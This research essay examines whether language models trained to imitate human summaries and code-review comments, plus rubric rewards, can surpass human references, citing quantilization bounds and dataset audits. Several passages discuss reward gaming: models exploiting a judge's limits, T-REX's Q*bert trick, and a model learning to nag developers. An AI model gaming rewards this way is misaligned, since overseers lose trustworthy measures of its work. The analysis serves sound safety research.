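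The rating scale also affects which risks an agent takes. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so the agent crosses. Christiano suggests making the ratings reflect the stakes. If a collapse lost the agent 1,000 points and a needless detour lost it 1, crossing would have an expected loss of 10 points and the detour about 1. A code review rubric could likewise deduct far more for a false claim about a bug than for a question that the code's author can answer in one line.

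Human judgments are consistent enough to train on, but they contain a lot of noise. In the Reddit summarization experiments, Stiennon and colleagues found that their trained labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%, where chance would give 50%. Even when two people agree, both can be wrong.

The argument fails when checking an answer takes as much work as producing it. To check the comment about the timing bug, a judge has to work out whether the test can read the table before the writer saves its row. A judge who checks only that the comment contains a problem, a reason and a fix will give full marks to a confident description of a bug that doesn't exist.

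### Selecting the best human answers

Human answers vary in quality, so a model that learns only from the top tenth can do better than the average answer. This approach needs no new theory of quality, and the model still learns only from text that people have written.

Selecting human references by a noisy score favors answers the judge overrated as well as better answers. If real differences in quality and the judge's errors contribute equally to the spread of scores, and both follow a bell curve, a reference that scores two standard deviations above the mean is on average only 1.4 standard deviations above it in quality. The stricter the selection, the larger the share of chosen answers that the judge overrated.

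Selection also makes the text less varied. *Quark* (2022), which trained language models to avoid toxic text, sorted samples into bands by their reward. Training on only the best band raised the reward and lowered toxicity compared with training on all the bands, but it also significantly reduced fluency and diversity. Those samples came from models, but training on a small set of selected human references could plausibly have the same effect.

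Selection also can't help if no reference meets all the criteria. In the running example, if no reviewer both explains the comment and proposes a fix, then no reference meets all three criteria, even though every part of a good comment is somewhere in the data.

### Averaging out individual errors

A model can outperform everyone it imitates without being trained on a reward. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) define the term as a model scoring higher than the best of the experts who produced its data. They first prove that this can't happen if the model copies the experts perfectly, assuming that all the experts answer the same mix of tasks. A perfect copy is an average of the experts, so its expected reward is the average of theirs, and at least one expert does as well or better.

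The result changes when the model samples at a low *temperature*, a setting that makes likely answers even more likely. Near zero, the model almost always gives its most likely answer, which amounts to a majority vote of the experts. If each expert chooses the best answer 40% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among six bad ones, a perfect copy of the experts is right 40% of the time, but the majority vote is always right because each bad answer gets only 10% of the votes.

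Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, with small models trained on records of online games that left out the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. At a temperature near zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at around a 1500 level. Lowering the temperature raised the share of the 1000 model's moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%, and most of the benefit came from a few critical positions.

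The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random blunders, but that random blunders don't explain the difference between 1500- and 2000-rated players. They also found less variety in the moves of the stronger dataset, although they could measure this only in common positions. They caution that their results concern removing errors and are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

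So the argument depends on people making different mistakes. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states the condition as uncorrelated errors. If the experts in the example above put their whole 60% on the same bad answer, the majority vote is always wrong. Review comments look more like this case, because reviewers tend to leave out the same things. In the earlier example of a hundred near-identical code changes, thirty had the comment "why do we need this". If the other seventy comments are all different, a temperature of 0.5 applied to whole comments raises "why do we need this" from 30% to 93% of the model's output.

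*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* describes two other ways a model can exceed the sources it imitates. It can learn from each expert's specialty, if experts mostly write about what they know. It can also combine pieces of knowledge that no one expert had together, if the data contains enough varied examples of such combinations. The second way might work when some reviewers explain and others propose fixes. Neither explains how a model could discover a skill that was absent from the data.

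A summarization result appears to support the averaging argument. *Learning by Semantic Similarity Makes Abstractive Summarization Better* (2020) compared reference summaries from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset with summaries by BART, which had learned the task by imitation alone. Crowd workers scored both for 50 articles on a scale from 1 to 4. BART averaged 3.10 and the references 2.81, with the largest gap in relevance (3.12 against 2.68). The result counts against a strict reading of the *Llama 2* cap.

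The researchers attribute the result to what BART had learned from other text before it saw any summaries, and to flaws in the references, one of which is about the fashion model Alessandra Ambrosio but never names her. The software also searched for high-probability text, which has much the same effect as a low temperature, so the experiment can't separate the effect of averaging from that of earlier training. Stiennon and colleagues similarly found that T5, another model trained by imitation, surpassed the references in this dataset. But their labelers also preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference, so the references were easy to surpass.

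The references' pass rate may therefore be a poor estimate of the imitation model's pass rate at the temperature people will use, so it's worth measuring the model's rate before crediting any gain to the rubric reward.

### Extrapolating from ranked examples

Even if all the human answers are poor, some are worse than others, and the differences might show how to improve on them. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, a method based on this idea. T-REX takes a set of recorded attempts ranked from worst to best and trains a network to give each attempt a higher total reward than those ranked below it. Reinforcement learning then maximizes the network's reward, which may keep rising past the best attempt in the set.

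The T-REX experiments used eight Atari games, with twelve recordings per game from partly trained agents. T-REX beat the best recording in seven games. It scored 221 in Breakout, against 32 for the best recording, and 32,346 in Q*bert, against 800. With recordings of human novices, it beat the best human attempt in three games out of five. When crowd workers ranked the agents' recordings, they got only between 63% and 88% of pairs right, but T-REX still outperformed the recordings in five of the eight games.

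In Hero, the eighth game, T-REX scored 0, against 13,235 for the best recording. Its learned reward had little relation to the true score on attempts better than those in the training set. In Pong, where T-REX beat the best recording, its learned reward favored long, close games. In Q*bert, the learned reward also extrapolated badly, and the high score came from a repeatable trick for making an enemy jump off the edge of the board. None of the recordings contained that trick.

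T-REX works when the features that separate bad answers from middling ones also separate good answers from excellent ones. With review comments, the network could easily learn to reward length. A twenty-word comment usually beats a four-word one because it has room for a reason, so ranking by length would order the references quite well. But the network would then also reward a 500-word comment about a spelling mistake. A rubric's criteria state what counts as better, so this doesn't have to be inferred from rankings. However, the criteria can also stop tracking quality outside the range of answers that people had in mind when they wrote them.

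A follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), avoids the need for human rankings by adding random noise to the demonstrations and treating the noisier versions as worse. This is less promising for text. Scrambling "why do we need this" makes it worse, but comparing the two versions provides no information about reasons or fixes.

### Learning from consequences

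The remaining argument is that a model can learn from the results of its actions, as a chess program learns from winning and losing. The reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make this argument in a 2025 essay, "Welcome to the Era of Experience", which The Decoder covered in *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. They expect agents to go beyond human data by learning from their own experience over long periods, with rewards from the environment rather than from a person's judgment in advance.

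This argument for rubrics is weaker than it may seem. A model trained on a rubric reward tries out its own answers, but the reward still comes from someone's prior opinion of what a good answer contains. To learn from experience in Silver and Sutton's sense, a code review model would need feedback on whether the test failed on slow machines or whether the fix worked, and a summarizer would need feedback on whether readers could act on its summaries.

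Such rewards are slow to collect, and the argument for them fails whenever the consequence that someone can measure differs from the one they want. For example, if the reward is whether the developer changes the code, a model might learn to nag, because a busy developer will often make a pointless change to end the discussion. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to the essay, strongly disputes its suggestion that making agents trained on such rewards follow instructions or care about people is straightforward.

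### What the references contain that the rubric doesn't

One argument for staying close to human answers is that they follow norms nobody thought to write into the rubric. Reviewers seldom insult a colleague, refer to a function that doesn't exist, or paste a password into a public comment. A model that imitates the references will mostly avoid these mistakes too, even though a rubric with three criteria covers none of them.

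Christiano considers the main attraction of a perfect copy to be that it never does anything the person wouldn't do. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend imitation against six arguments that a sufficiently advanced model trained to imitate people would put humanity at risk of extinction. But their conclusion is about catastrophe, and a model that is safe in that sense can still write useless comments. An imperfect copy might also do things the person wouldn't, as the block-stacking robot illustrates.

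The judge's limited ability is another reason for caution. Christiano notes that an approval-directed agent is limited by its own ability or its overseer's, whichever is lower, because it takes an action only if the action looks good to both. Once the model knows more than the judge about a question, it can earn extra reward only by giving answers that look better to the judge. A stronger judge raises the limit but doesn't remove it. The rubric reward is not a reliable measure of comments that no person can check.

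### How much hidden harm selection can add

Jessica Taylor worked out how much risk a given amount of selection adds. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes a *quantilizer*, which ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by expected value and picks at random from the top share of them. That distribution might be the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one.

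The same calculation applies if we keep only the human answers that pass a rubric. Let γ(y) be the probability of answer y among the references, p₀ the share that passes, and c(y) any cost that the rubric doesn't measure, where c(y) is never negative. Removing the failing answers divides the probability of each passing one by p₀, so

new expected cost = Σ γ(y)·c(y)/p₀ over passing answers ≤ (1/p₀) · Σ γ(y)·c(y) over all answers

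The inequality holds because the sum on the right also includes the failing answers, whose hidden costs are never negative. Selection therefore multiplies the expected hidden cost by at most 1/p₀, which is 10 if one answer in ten passes and 512 if one in 512 does.

If one human comment in a thousand leads a developer to open a security hole, the rate after selection is at most 1% at p₀ = 0.1 and at most 51% at p₀ = 1/512. It reaches these limits only if every harmful comment passes the rubric. If harm is unrelated to passing, the rate stays at one in a thousand.

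A similar bound holds for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and a pass/fail reward, if training reaches the exact optimum. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every passing answer by p/p₀, where p₀ is the starting model's pass rate and p is the new one. Raising the pass rate from 10% to 45% can therefore multiply a hidden harm by at most 4.5.

A small KL divergence alone doesn't give this protection, because it is an average. Suppose a policy follows the starting model 99% of the time and otherwise gives one particular answer whose original probability was one in a billion. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.15 nats, but that answer is now ten million times as common. If the answer is disastrous, the expected harm can rise by nearly the same factor. A policy that collapses onto one phrasing has this problem.

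The bound also weakens over repeated decisions, a limitation that MIRI mentions. If harm depends on a combination of five comments and the model selects each one separately at p₀ = 0.1, the combination can become 10⁵ times as likely.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) turned the bound into a rule for how hard to select. It splits an answer's true value into the stated reward and a hidden part, and assumes that the hidden part lowers the references' value by no more than k on average. If the hidden part can only lower an answer's value, selecting the top share q guarantees an expected value of at least the selected answers' mean reward minus k/q. The table uses invented rewards and k = 0.02.

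| Share of references kept (q) | Mean rubric reward | Largest hidden loss (k/q) | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

Moderate selection is best here, and extreme selection is worse than none. But the result changes if the rubric overlooks large merits as well as harms. The references' good hidden average might then come from a few brilliant questions that helped authors find serious bugs, and the rubric would reject those questions. Carey proves that if hidden merits and harms are both unlimited, only plain imitation has any guarantee. If merits are unlimited but harms are not, the best guarantee always comes from either imitation or full optimization, not from selection in between.

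The experiments gave less clear results than the theorems. Carey trained programs on a flawed reward in three simulated tasks and compared their performance on the true reward. Programs that fully optimized the flawed reward gamed it in all three. In a hopping-robot task, where the flawed reward was for leaning forward, imitating the top 1% of human attempts clearly beat imitating all of them. Selection did somewhat worse than plain imitation in the other two tasks. One of these, a pinball game, was the only task of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey points out that the programs learned from a limited number of attempts and only approximated the selected distribution. A developer with a few hundred passing references would have the same two problems.

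### Poor references as an anchor

One objection is that a bound relative to bad references guarantees little. If one reference in ten misleads the developer, a bound of ten times the reference rate allows every answer to mislead. MIRI likewise notes that quantilizing depends strongly on which distribution is trusted.

This reply is right about some faults but not others. *When to use quantilization*, Carey's less formal account, states the assumption behind the bound, which is that teachers may forget some failures when they specify a reward but should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. Reviewers very often give no reason for a request, but that fault doesn't weaken the bound if the rubric requires a reason, because selection then removes it. The bound depends on whether the references are sound on the points the rubric leaves out, and the pass rate provides almost no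 information about that.

A rubric could well omit some common faults in by-product data. For example, many review comments depend on an earlier message, and some news references end with a link to an unrelated story. If no criterion requires an answer to make sense on its own, selection can leave these faults in place or even make them more common. Reading a few hundred references for faults the rubric doesn't cover would be an easy precaution.

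The developer can also choose a different anchor, one whose answers pass the rubric more often. If 50% of answers pass instead of 10%, hidden faults can increase at most twofold instead of tenfold. The model before imitation training may pass more often than the human references do, but the bound would then be relative to the model's own hidden faults, and nobody has shown that those are small.

The other option is to produce new human references, and Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes one way to do so. A person and a model both attempt a task, and an evaluator guesses who did which. Each tries to pass for the other, but the person must always complete the task. The model can learn the task this way only if both can do it in ways the evaluator can't tell apart.

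In code review, a simpler version would be to pay experienced reviewers to write one comment on each change, using only the lines the model sees. They could explain the five-second pause in full, since they would know nobody was going to reply.

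## Audits of human summaries and code review comments

The simplest way to find out how human references would do on a rubric is to score those in existing datasets. Several groups have done this for news summaries and code review comments, mostly by hand and with a few hundred examples at a time. These audits can in principle supply the pass rate p₀ that the formulas for combined training need, but the result depends heavily on who sets the standard. Four audits of the same code review dataset accepted 8%, 52%, 64% and 71% of the comments they sampled.

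### Facts that the article doesn't contain

A summary should at least contain nothing that its article doesn't support. In *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021) checked by hand whether 600 references met this standard, 200 each from Gigaword, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail. Gigaword pairs a passage of about 30 words from a news story with a headline, and XSum pairs a full article with a summary of about 21 words.

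Each reference got the first label that fitted from a list of six. Three labels mark faults: the reference breaks off or is unrelated to the article; it names a person, date or event that the article doesn't mention; or it relies on some other idea absent from the article. The remaining labels sort the references without these faults by how the writer produced them, from near-copying to paraphrase to inference.

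| Dataset | Faulty | Mostly copied | Paraphrased or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 18% | 18% | 64% |
| Gigaword | 44.5% | 24.5% | 31% |
| XSum | 55% | 0% | 45% |

Two annotators labeled the references independently and agreed on about 70% of them before discussing the rest. Some of their disagreements may have been about whether a sound reference was a paraphrase or an inference, which wouldn't affect the share of faulty references.

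The faults vary a lot in severity. One Gigaword passage reports a rugby match between the United States and Uruguay, and its reference is "London testing, please ignore." Another reference is a good headline about a ceasefire, but it ends with the journalist's byline, "by Carole Landry". Deleting those three words would fix it, yet a pass/fail count records both references as failures.

XSum's rate is high because its references are first-line summaries, as *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) describes them. Suppose an article's first sentence gives a nurse's name, age and home town, and the rest calls her "she". If the dataset stores the first sentence as the summary and the rest as the article, the summary contains three facts that the article lacks. The journalist made no mistake, and a reader of the whole page would find nothing unsupported.

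Even though the journalist was right, a model that sees only the shortened article can reproduce such a reference only by guessing. Gilhuly and Shahzad ask whether references like these are impossible examples that encourage a model to invent facts. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020) had already drawn attention to unfaithful references in XSum.

The 18% for CNN/Daily Mail is the lowest of the three figures, but a rubric could fail more of those references. Tejaswin and colleagues tested whether the article supports the reference, not whether the reference covers the article's main points, so three accurate bullet points about minor details would count as sound.

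### CNN/Daily Mail highlights beside ten newer summaries

Crowd workers have written ten additional summaries for each of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles. *References Matter* (2025) measured how similar the original highlights were to these newer summaries, treating the highlights as if a summarization system had produced them. It did the same for the output of 16 older systems and four recent language models.

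The original highlights scored below every system, with one exception, on metrics that count shared words and phrases, such as ROUGE and BLEU. They scored close to the recent language models on BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words and so gives credit for synonyms. On BLEURT, a network trained on human ratings, they scored above all but one of the older systems and below all four language models. The highlights did better on the metrics that depend less on exact wording, which suggests that part of their deficit is stylistic.

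Similarity to ten other summaries is also a poor measure of quality, because a good summary that chooses unusual facts or words can score badly. Human summaries of the same article had an average ROUGE-L score of only about 28.5 out of 100 when compared with one another. The highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries of an article differed by about 35 ROUGE-1 points on average, whereas the outputs of all the systems differed by less than 20. The crowd workers had also followed guidelines for writing summaries, while the publishers' bullets were written for a different purpose, so the comparison partly measures how well the bullets follow guidelines their writers never saw.

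Direct ratings are better evidence, and the same researchers collected some for a different dataset, GUMSum, whose summaries were written by people following explicit guidelines so that each could stand in for the original text. Three master's students in computational linguistics rated summaries of 48 documents in 12 genres on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which ones people had written. Claude 3.5, which did best overall, averaged 4.75 for coherence, compared with 4.54 for the human references. Both averaged 4.48 for consistency with the source, and Claude 3.5 scored slightly higher for fluency (4.82 to 4.70) and relevance (4.26 to 4.22).

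A gap that small would hardly cause a conflict between imitation and a rubric reward. It fits the explanation that references from news sites are poor samples of human work, since people who set out to write a summary do about as well as a good model. But the documents and the raters' instructions differ from those in the CNN/Daily Mail audits, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly.

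### BBC summaries checked fact by fact

The XL-Sum dataset pairs each BBC article with the bold summary its journalist wrote. Its creators reviewed some of the English summaries by hand and found that 37.37% contained information that a reader couldn't infer from the article. Some of these cases are harmless, as when the summary gives a person's full name and the article uses only the surname.

Gilhuly and Shahzad repeated the check automatically on 6,370 English articles of 100 to 400 words. They left out shorter articles because summaries of those very often contained extra facts. GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the summaries in two tests. In the first, it wrote three or four yes-or-no questions about a summary and answered them twice, once from the summary and once from the article. The score was the share of answers that matched. In the second, it listed the facts in the summary and marked each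 as true or false according to the article.

| Summaries | Matching answers | Facts supported | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC references | 0.620 | 0.686 | 20.6 |
| TextRank, which copies two sentences from the article | 0.798 | 0.879 | 51.5 |
| BART | 0.831 | 0.876 | 51.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.806 | 0.899 | 39.0 |

TextRank is a check on the judge because it copies whole sentences, so nearly all its facts should be supported. The judge still rejected 12% of them. A score of about 0.88 is therefore close to the best possible on this test, and the BBC references score 0.19 lower.

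Gilhuly and Shahzad also had the judge check each summary against itself, where every fact is true by definition. It accepted 93.9% of the facts from the BBC references and 88.8% of those from TextRank. The judge was, if anything, more reliable on the references, so its errors can't explain their low score. A bias toward its own writing can't explain the score either, since TextRank and BART also scored well above the references.

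The average doesn't determine the pass rate, which also depends on how the unsupported facts are spread across references. A 20-word summary contains few facts, so one unsupported detail lowers its score a lot. Suppose a typical reference has three facts and a rubric requires all of them to be supported. If each fact independently has a 68.6% chance of support, about 32% of references pass. If the unsupported facts all fall in the same references, about 69% pass. In XL-Sum's own hand review, about 63% passed, which is near the upper figure.

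The BBC journalists also had a different aim, to interest people in reading on. One article describes a county council's plan for a Robin Hood attraction and a city council's plan to redevelop its castle site. The reference summary is "Sherwood Forest could get a £13m Robin Hood-themed attraction under new plans", while GPT-3.5-Turbo's summary covers both plans. GPT-3.5-Turbo's summary would score higher on a rubric that rewards coverage, though the reference may be better at helping someone decide whether to open the article.

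Gilhuly and Shahzad also ran both tests on a set of high-quality human summaries from an earlier benchmark. These scored 0.761 for matching answers and 0.856 for supported facts, which is 0.14 and 0.17 above the BBC references, respectively. The paper puts both gains at about 0.23, but its own scores don't support that. The score for supported facts is about level with that of Falcon-40B, the weakest model on that test. The benchmark used other, longer articles, so this is not a controlled comparison. Even so, a gap this large between human summaries makes it hard to argue that the BBC references show the limit of what people can do.

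### Review comments on nine criteria

Review comments have no article to check against, so auditors have to decide what a comment is for. Lu and colleagues made the most detailed attempt, applying their nine criteria to 100 comments from each of two datasets. The Tufano dataset consists of Java functions, while CodeReviewer covers several programming languages and shows only the changed code.

Five graduate students with at least six years of programming experience scored each comment from 1 to 10 on every criterion. Lu and colleagues counted anything below 6 as poor. GPT-4 then scored 1,000 comments from each dataset.

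| Criterion | Tufano mean (students) | CodeReviewer mean (students) | CodeReviewer poor (students) | CodeReviewer poor (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 8.68 | 9.21 | 1% | 0.8% |
| Brevity | 8.99 | 9.03 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Completeness | 7.61 | 7.40 | 31% | 39.5% |
| Relevance to the code | 7.07 | 6.41 | 48% | 12.4% |
| Specificity | 6.43 | 6.36 | 35% | 22.9% |
| Pointing to the exact place | 4.89 | 6.32 | 43% | 20.4% |
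| Identifying the problem | 5.40 | 5.78 | 52% | 30.7% |
| Explaining it | 4.70 | 5.23 | 57% | 33.1% |
| Practical advice | 5.81 | 5.08 | 64% | 33.5% |

The comments are short and easy to read, but they often don't explain the problem or suggest a fix, as one would expect of notes between colleagues who can ask each other questions. Whether comments pass also depends heavily on how a rubric combines the criteria. The plain average of the nine CodeReviewer means is 6.8, which is above the students' own threshold of 6. When scores are averaged, a comment like "Why do we need this" could score high on readability and brevity, which would partly offset its lack of explanation.

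GPT-4 was more lenient than the students on most criteria. Completeness was the main exception, especially in the Tufano dataset, where GPT-4 marked 61% of comments as poor and the students marked 20%. Lu and colleagues explain that people with limited time struggle to notice issues a comment leaves out. But the criterion is an odd fit for this data, because it requires a comment to cover every issue in the code, whereas reviewers usually post a separate comment for each issue and the dataset stores each comment separately.

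This audit is best known for finding that less than 10% of the comments are good enough to serve as references. The test included three conditions besides the nine criteria. A comment had to concern a defect or a possible improvement, as 64% of the Tufano sample and 39% of the CodeReviewer sample did. It couldn't be phrased as a question, which ruled out 38% and 46%, respectively. It also had to make sense from the displayed code alone, which ruled out 45% and 54%, and some comments failed both of these last two conditions. Only 3% of the Tufano comments and 8% of the CodeReviewer comments passed the whole test, and many of those dealt with typos or simple syntax errors.

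If the last three conditions were independent, they alone would leave about 10% of the CodeReviewer comments, before considering quality. So the 8% may reflect the purpose and setting of the comments more than how well people wrote them. The sample is also small, and eight acceptable comments in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 15%.

One comment that Lu and colleagues list as unsuitable illustrates the difference. The reviewer asks the developer not to rename some variables yet, because renaming would cause trouble for people who maintain private patches, and suggests making that change separately. The comment contains a problem, a reason and a proposed fix, so it would get full marks on the three-part rubric from the running example. But it opens with a question, and a model given only the code would have no information about the private patches.

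Lu and colleagues then scored five comment generators built on open-source review comments, on other code with known problems. The students gave the generators' explanations average scores between 1.0 and 1.4 out of 10. A sixth tool, which gave GPT-4 the nine criteria and three examples, came first in every ranking by both the students and GPT-4. But nobody scored that tool and the human references on the same code, so the result doesn't show that the tool writes better comments than reviewers.

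### Ratings against a machine-written checklist

*CRScore* (Naik, Alenius and colleagues, 2024) compares the human reference with the output of nine systems on 293 CodeReviewer changes in Python, Java and JavaScript. Two raters scored both using a checklist of points that a comment on each change might cover.

A small language model, trained on examples from GPT-4, drafted the checklist by describing what the change did and what it might lead to. Code analysis tools added faults they found, such as overlong functions. The raters, a graduate student and an undergraduate who were both co-authors, found about 83% of the model's claims correct. They removed claims that were wrong or unverifiable, added missing points, and then rated each comment from 1 to 5.

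| Comments | Conciseness | Comprehensiveness | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 3.05 | 1.88 | 2.13 |
| Average of the nine systems | 2.57 | 1.84 | 1.99 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.63 | 2.65 | 2.90 |

The references compare well with the average system partly because two of the nine systems were simple baselines that the researchers expected to do badly. One, which retrieved the comment on the most similar older change, scored 1.07 for relevance. Without those two, the average rises to 2.23, slightly above the references. Four of the nine systems beat the references on relevance. A model trained on this dataset's comments scored 1.92, slightly below the references.

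The names of the criteria are misleading. "Conciseness" is the share of the comment that relates to the checklist, so a long comment can get a 5. "Comprehensiveness" is the share of the checklist that the comment covers, and relevance has to fall between the two. Each change had nearly five checklist items on average, and under the raters' guidelines a comment that covers only one item gets about 2 for comprehensiveness. The references' average of 1.88 is about what we would expect if reviewers usually raised one point and sometimes raised something that wasn't on the list.

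Many items in the draft checklist are plain descriptions of the change. When a change adds a column to a database table, the checklist includes the facts that the column is new and that existing rows won't have a value for it. A reviewer has little reason to tell the person who wrote the change that the column is new. In the running example, the full comment about the timing bug might well get a 2 for comprehensiveness because it omits the test's longer running time. Training on such a score would reward a model for mentioning everything it could.

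A machine-written list can also anchor the raters, who may come to think that a good comment should mention whatever the model listed. Naik and colleagues reply that the raters edited the lists. They also point out that GPT-4o, which never saw the lists, agreed with the raters better (a rank correlation of 0.61) than their own list-based metric did (0.54). This is decent evidence that the ratings don't unduly favor the metric, but it doesn't settle whether they favor language models over people, because GPT-4o may notice the same things another model would list. A better test would be to have some raters score the comments without a list, or with one written by experienced reviewers.

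The raters gave the highest possible relevance score to a generated comment that read "Why do we need these imports?" Lu and colleagues would have excluded that comment because it is a question.

The human references ranked lower on an automatic metric than they did with human raters. Naik and colleagues' metric compares each sentence of a comment with the original checklist and counts the close matches. Among the references and nine systems, the references came fifth on the raters' average relevance scores but eighth on the metric. The metric also placed them below the model trained on this dataset, which the raters had placed below the references. Using such a metric as a reward would penalize human comments more heavily than the raters did, even though it was meant to approximate their judgments.

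### One dataset and four pass rates

Centellas-Claros and colleagues drew 383 pairs at random from the 117,739 training examples in the CodeReviewer data. Two postgraduate researchers decided whether each comment was actionable feedback that a model could be expected to give after seeing only the change. Their agreement was good (0.76, where 1 is perfect). They rejected 184 comments, or 48%.

The 98 rejected comments that proposed no change were 56 questions, 32 remarks, 9 general comments on the change under review and one piece of chit-chat. Among the 61 context-dependent comments, 14 refer to other lines in the same file, one to another part of the same change, one to an earlier comment and one to a link. The other 44 might be useful, but nobody could have inferred them from the change under review alone. The remaining 25 rejected comments were ambiguous.

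In an example from Naik and colleagues, a reviewer writes, "Don't redefine, just import the existing one in cmdline.py". The instruction is clear and the fix is easy, but a model can't determine that the definition exists without access to the project's other files.

By a rough estimate from these counts, showing the model the whole file, the rest of the change and the earlier comments should make at least 16 of the rejected comments acceptable, or 60 if it also resolved all 44 of the harder cases. The share of acceptable comments would rise from 52% to between 56% and 68%, so missing context is a large part of the problem but not most of it.

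In a sample of 270 CodeReviewer comments from *Too Noisy To Learn* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), 98 were unsuitable. Centellas-Claros and colleagues reused this sample. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) gives the definition that Liu and colleagues used.

| Audit | What a comment had to do | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Meet the quality criteria, concern a defect or improvement, not be a question, and make sense from the displayed code | 8% |
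| Centellas-Claros and colleagues | Give actionable feedback that a model could infer from the change | 52% |
| Liu and colleagues | Explicitly ask for a change that would improve the code | 64% |
| Chen and colleagues | Have a clear intention and a reason | 71% |

Centellas-Claros and colleagues cite an estimate from Liu and colleagues that 25% of comments are unsuitable, although the sample they reused works out at 36%, and a figure of 38% from a 2024 study by Tufano and colleagues. Both cited figures are well below the 92% that follows from the audit by Lu and colleagues.

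Most of the spread comes from differences in what each group required, but the raters must also have differed in strictness. The students working with Lu and colleagues rated 57% of the comments poor on explanation, so at most 43% had an adequate explanation by their standard. Yet 71% met the standard of Chen and colleagues, who also required a reason.

Using the 71% figure instead of the 8% figure lowers the divergence needed to train a model that always passes from 2.5 nats to 0.3, and the largest possible increase in hidden harms from a factor of 12.5 to 1.4.

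Two language models can apply the same rubric very differently. Centellas-Claros and colleagues gave two models the written criteria of Liu and colleagues and asked them to sort the 383 pairs. When given both the comment and the code, GPT-3.5 accepted 183 comments (48%) and GPT-4o-mini accepted 29 (8%). The human raters had accepted 199.

GPT-3.5 accepted about as many comments as the human raters did, but it was barely better than chance at picking the same ones. The raters had accepted 60% of the comments it accepted, compared with 55% for random labels. It did better when it saw the comment without the code, which suggests that it relied largely on the wording. Adding the new categories to the instructions didn't help much. These are old models, and current ones may do much better, but an automatic judge's pass rate could still be close to the human rate even if the judge accepted the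 wrong comments.

A comment can meet these criteria and still be false. Li and colleagues set the human references aside as flawed and had language models judge comments from four automated reviewers on 328 Java changes. The system that asked for improvements most often did so in 97.8% of its comments, but only 63.6% of them were judged fully accurate. The system that asked least often, at 79.6%, had the highest share of fully accurate comments, at 74.9%. A reward for asking for improvements would have favored the less accurate of these two systems. Li and colleagues didn't score the human comments, so their study doesn't show how human reviewers compare on either measure.

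### How summaries and review comments compare

The summary audits mostly check whether a fact appears in the source article, which two people can settle by reading it. The share of faulty references still varies from 18% to 55%, but much of that variation comes from how each dataset was collected. Auditing code review comments first requires an opinion about what a comment should do, and the four groups above reached quite different opinions about the same data.

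The summary audits provide more evidence than the code review audits about which of the three explanations accounts for a low human score. They provide some evidence that the datasets hold poor samples, because human summaries written to guidelines score close to those from good models, and the better benchmark summaries are more accurate than the BBC ones. None of the code review audits includes comments that people wrote to stand alone, so the low scores could mean either that reviewers could easily write better comments or that the criteria are stricter than reviewers can normally meet.

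None of the audits checked what happened after a comment was posted. Among the 56 questions that Centellas-Claros and colleagues rejected, some probably led a developer to find a bug or delete unnecessary code, and others probably got a one-line answer and changed nothing. Their audit counts both kinds as failures, although the first kind served the purpose of code review.

None of the nine criteria, the three ratings or the categories of unsuitable comments covers tact either, although tact may be one reason why reviewers ask questions instead of giving orders. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026), which describes a pipeline for cleaning up review comments, includes civility among its criteria, along with clarity and conciseness. If politeness is part of what makes human comments good, the other audits don't count it in reviewers' favor.

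For a developer cleaning a dataset, the type of fault matters more than the total, because different faults need different repairs. The developer can delete a byline at the end of a headline. Putting the facts from the first sentence back into the article makes an XSum reference fair, though the model could then copy them. A review comment that mentions another file needs that file in the input. A bare question can't be repaired without knowing what the reviewer had in mind, so the developer has to leave it out or ask someone to write a new comment.

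## Comparisons with people who wrote for the purpose

New answers from people paid to do the task can help show whether a dataset contains poor samples of human work or the rubric requires more than people normally provide. The first explanation fits news summaries well. The second seems to fit physicians' answers to medical questions better, although those answers are also much shorter than the models'. The closest comparison for code review uses comments from ordinary reviewers, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

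### Freelance writers and news summaries

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had crowd workers rate summaries by ten language models alongside the reference summaries from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. The best model was Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The references scored below most of the automatic systems.

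The researchers then hired six freelance writers through Upwork. The writers had experience with blog posts, product descriptions and similar text, and had passed a trial on five articles. They earned $4 per summary and spent about 12 to 15 minutes on each. The instructions asked for summaries of around 50 words, as if for a newsletter that keeps readers up to date. For XSum, the writers saw the whole article, including the opening sentence that the dataset normally removes.

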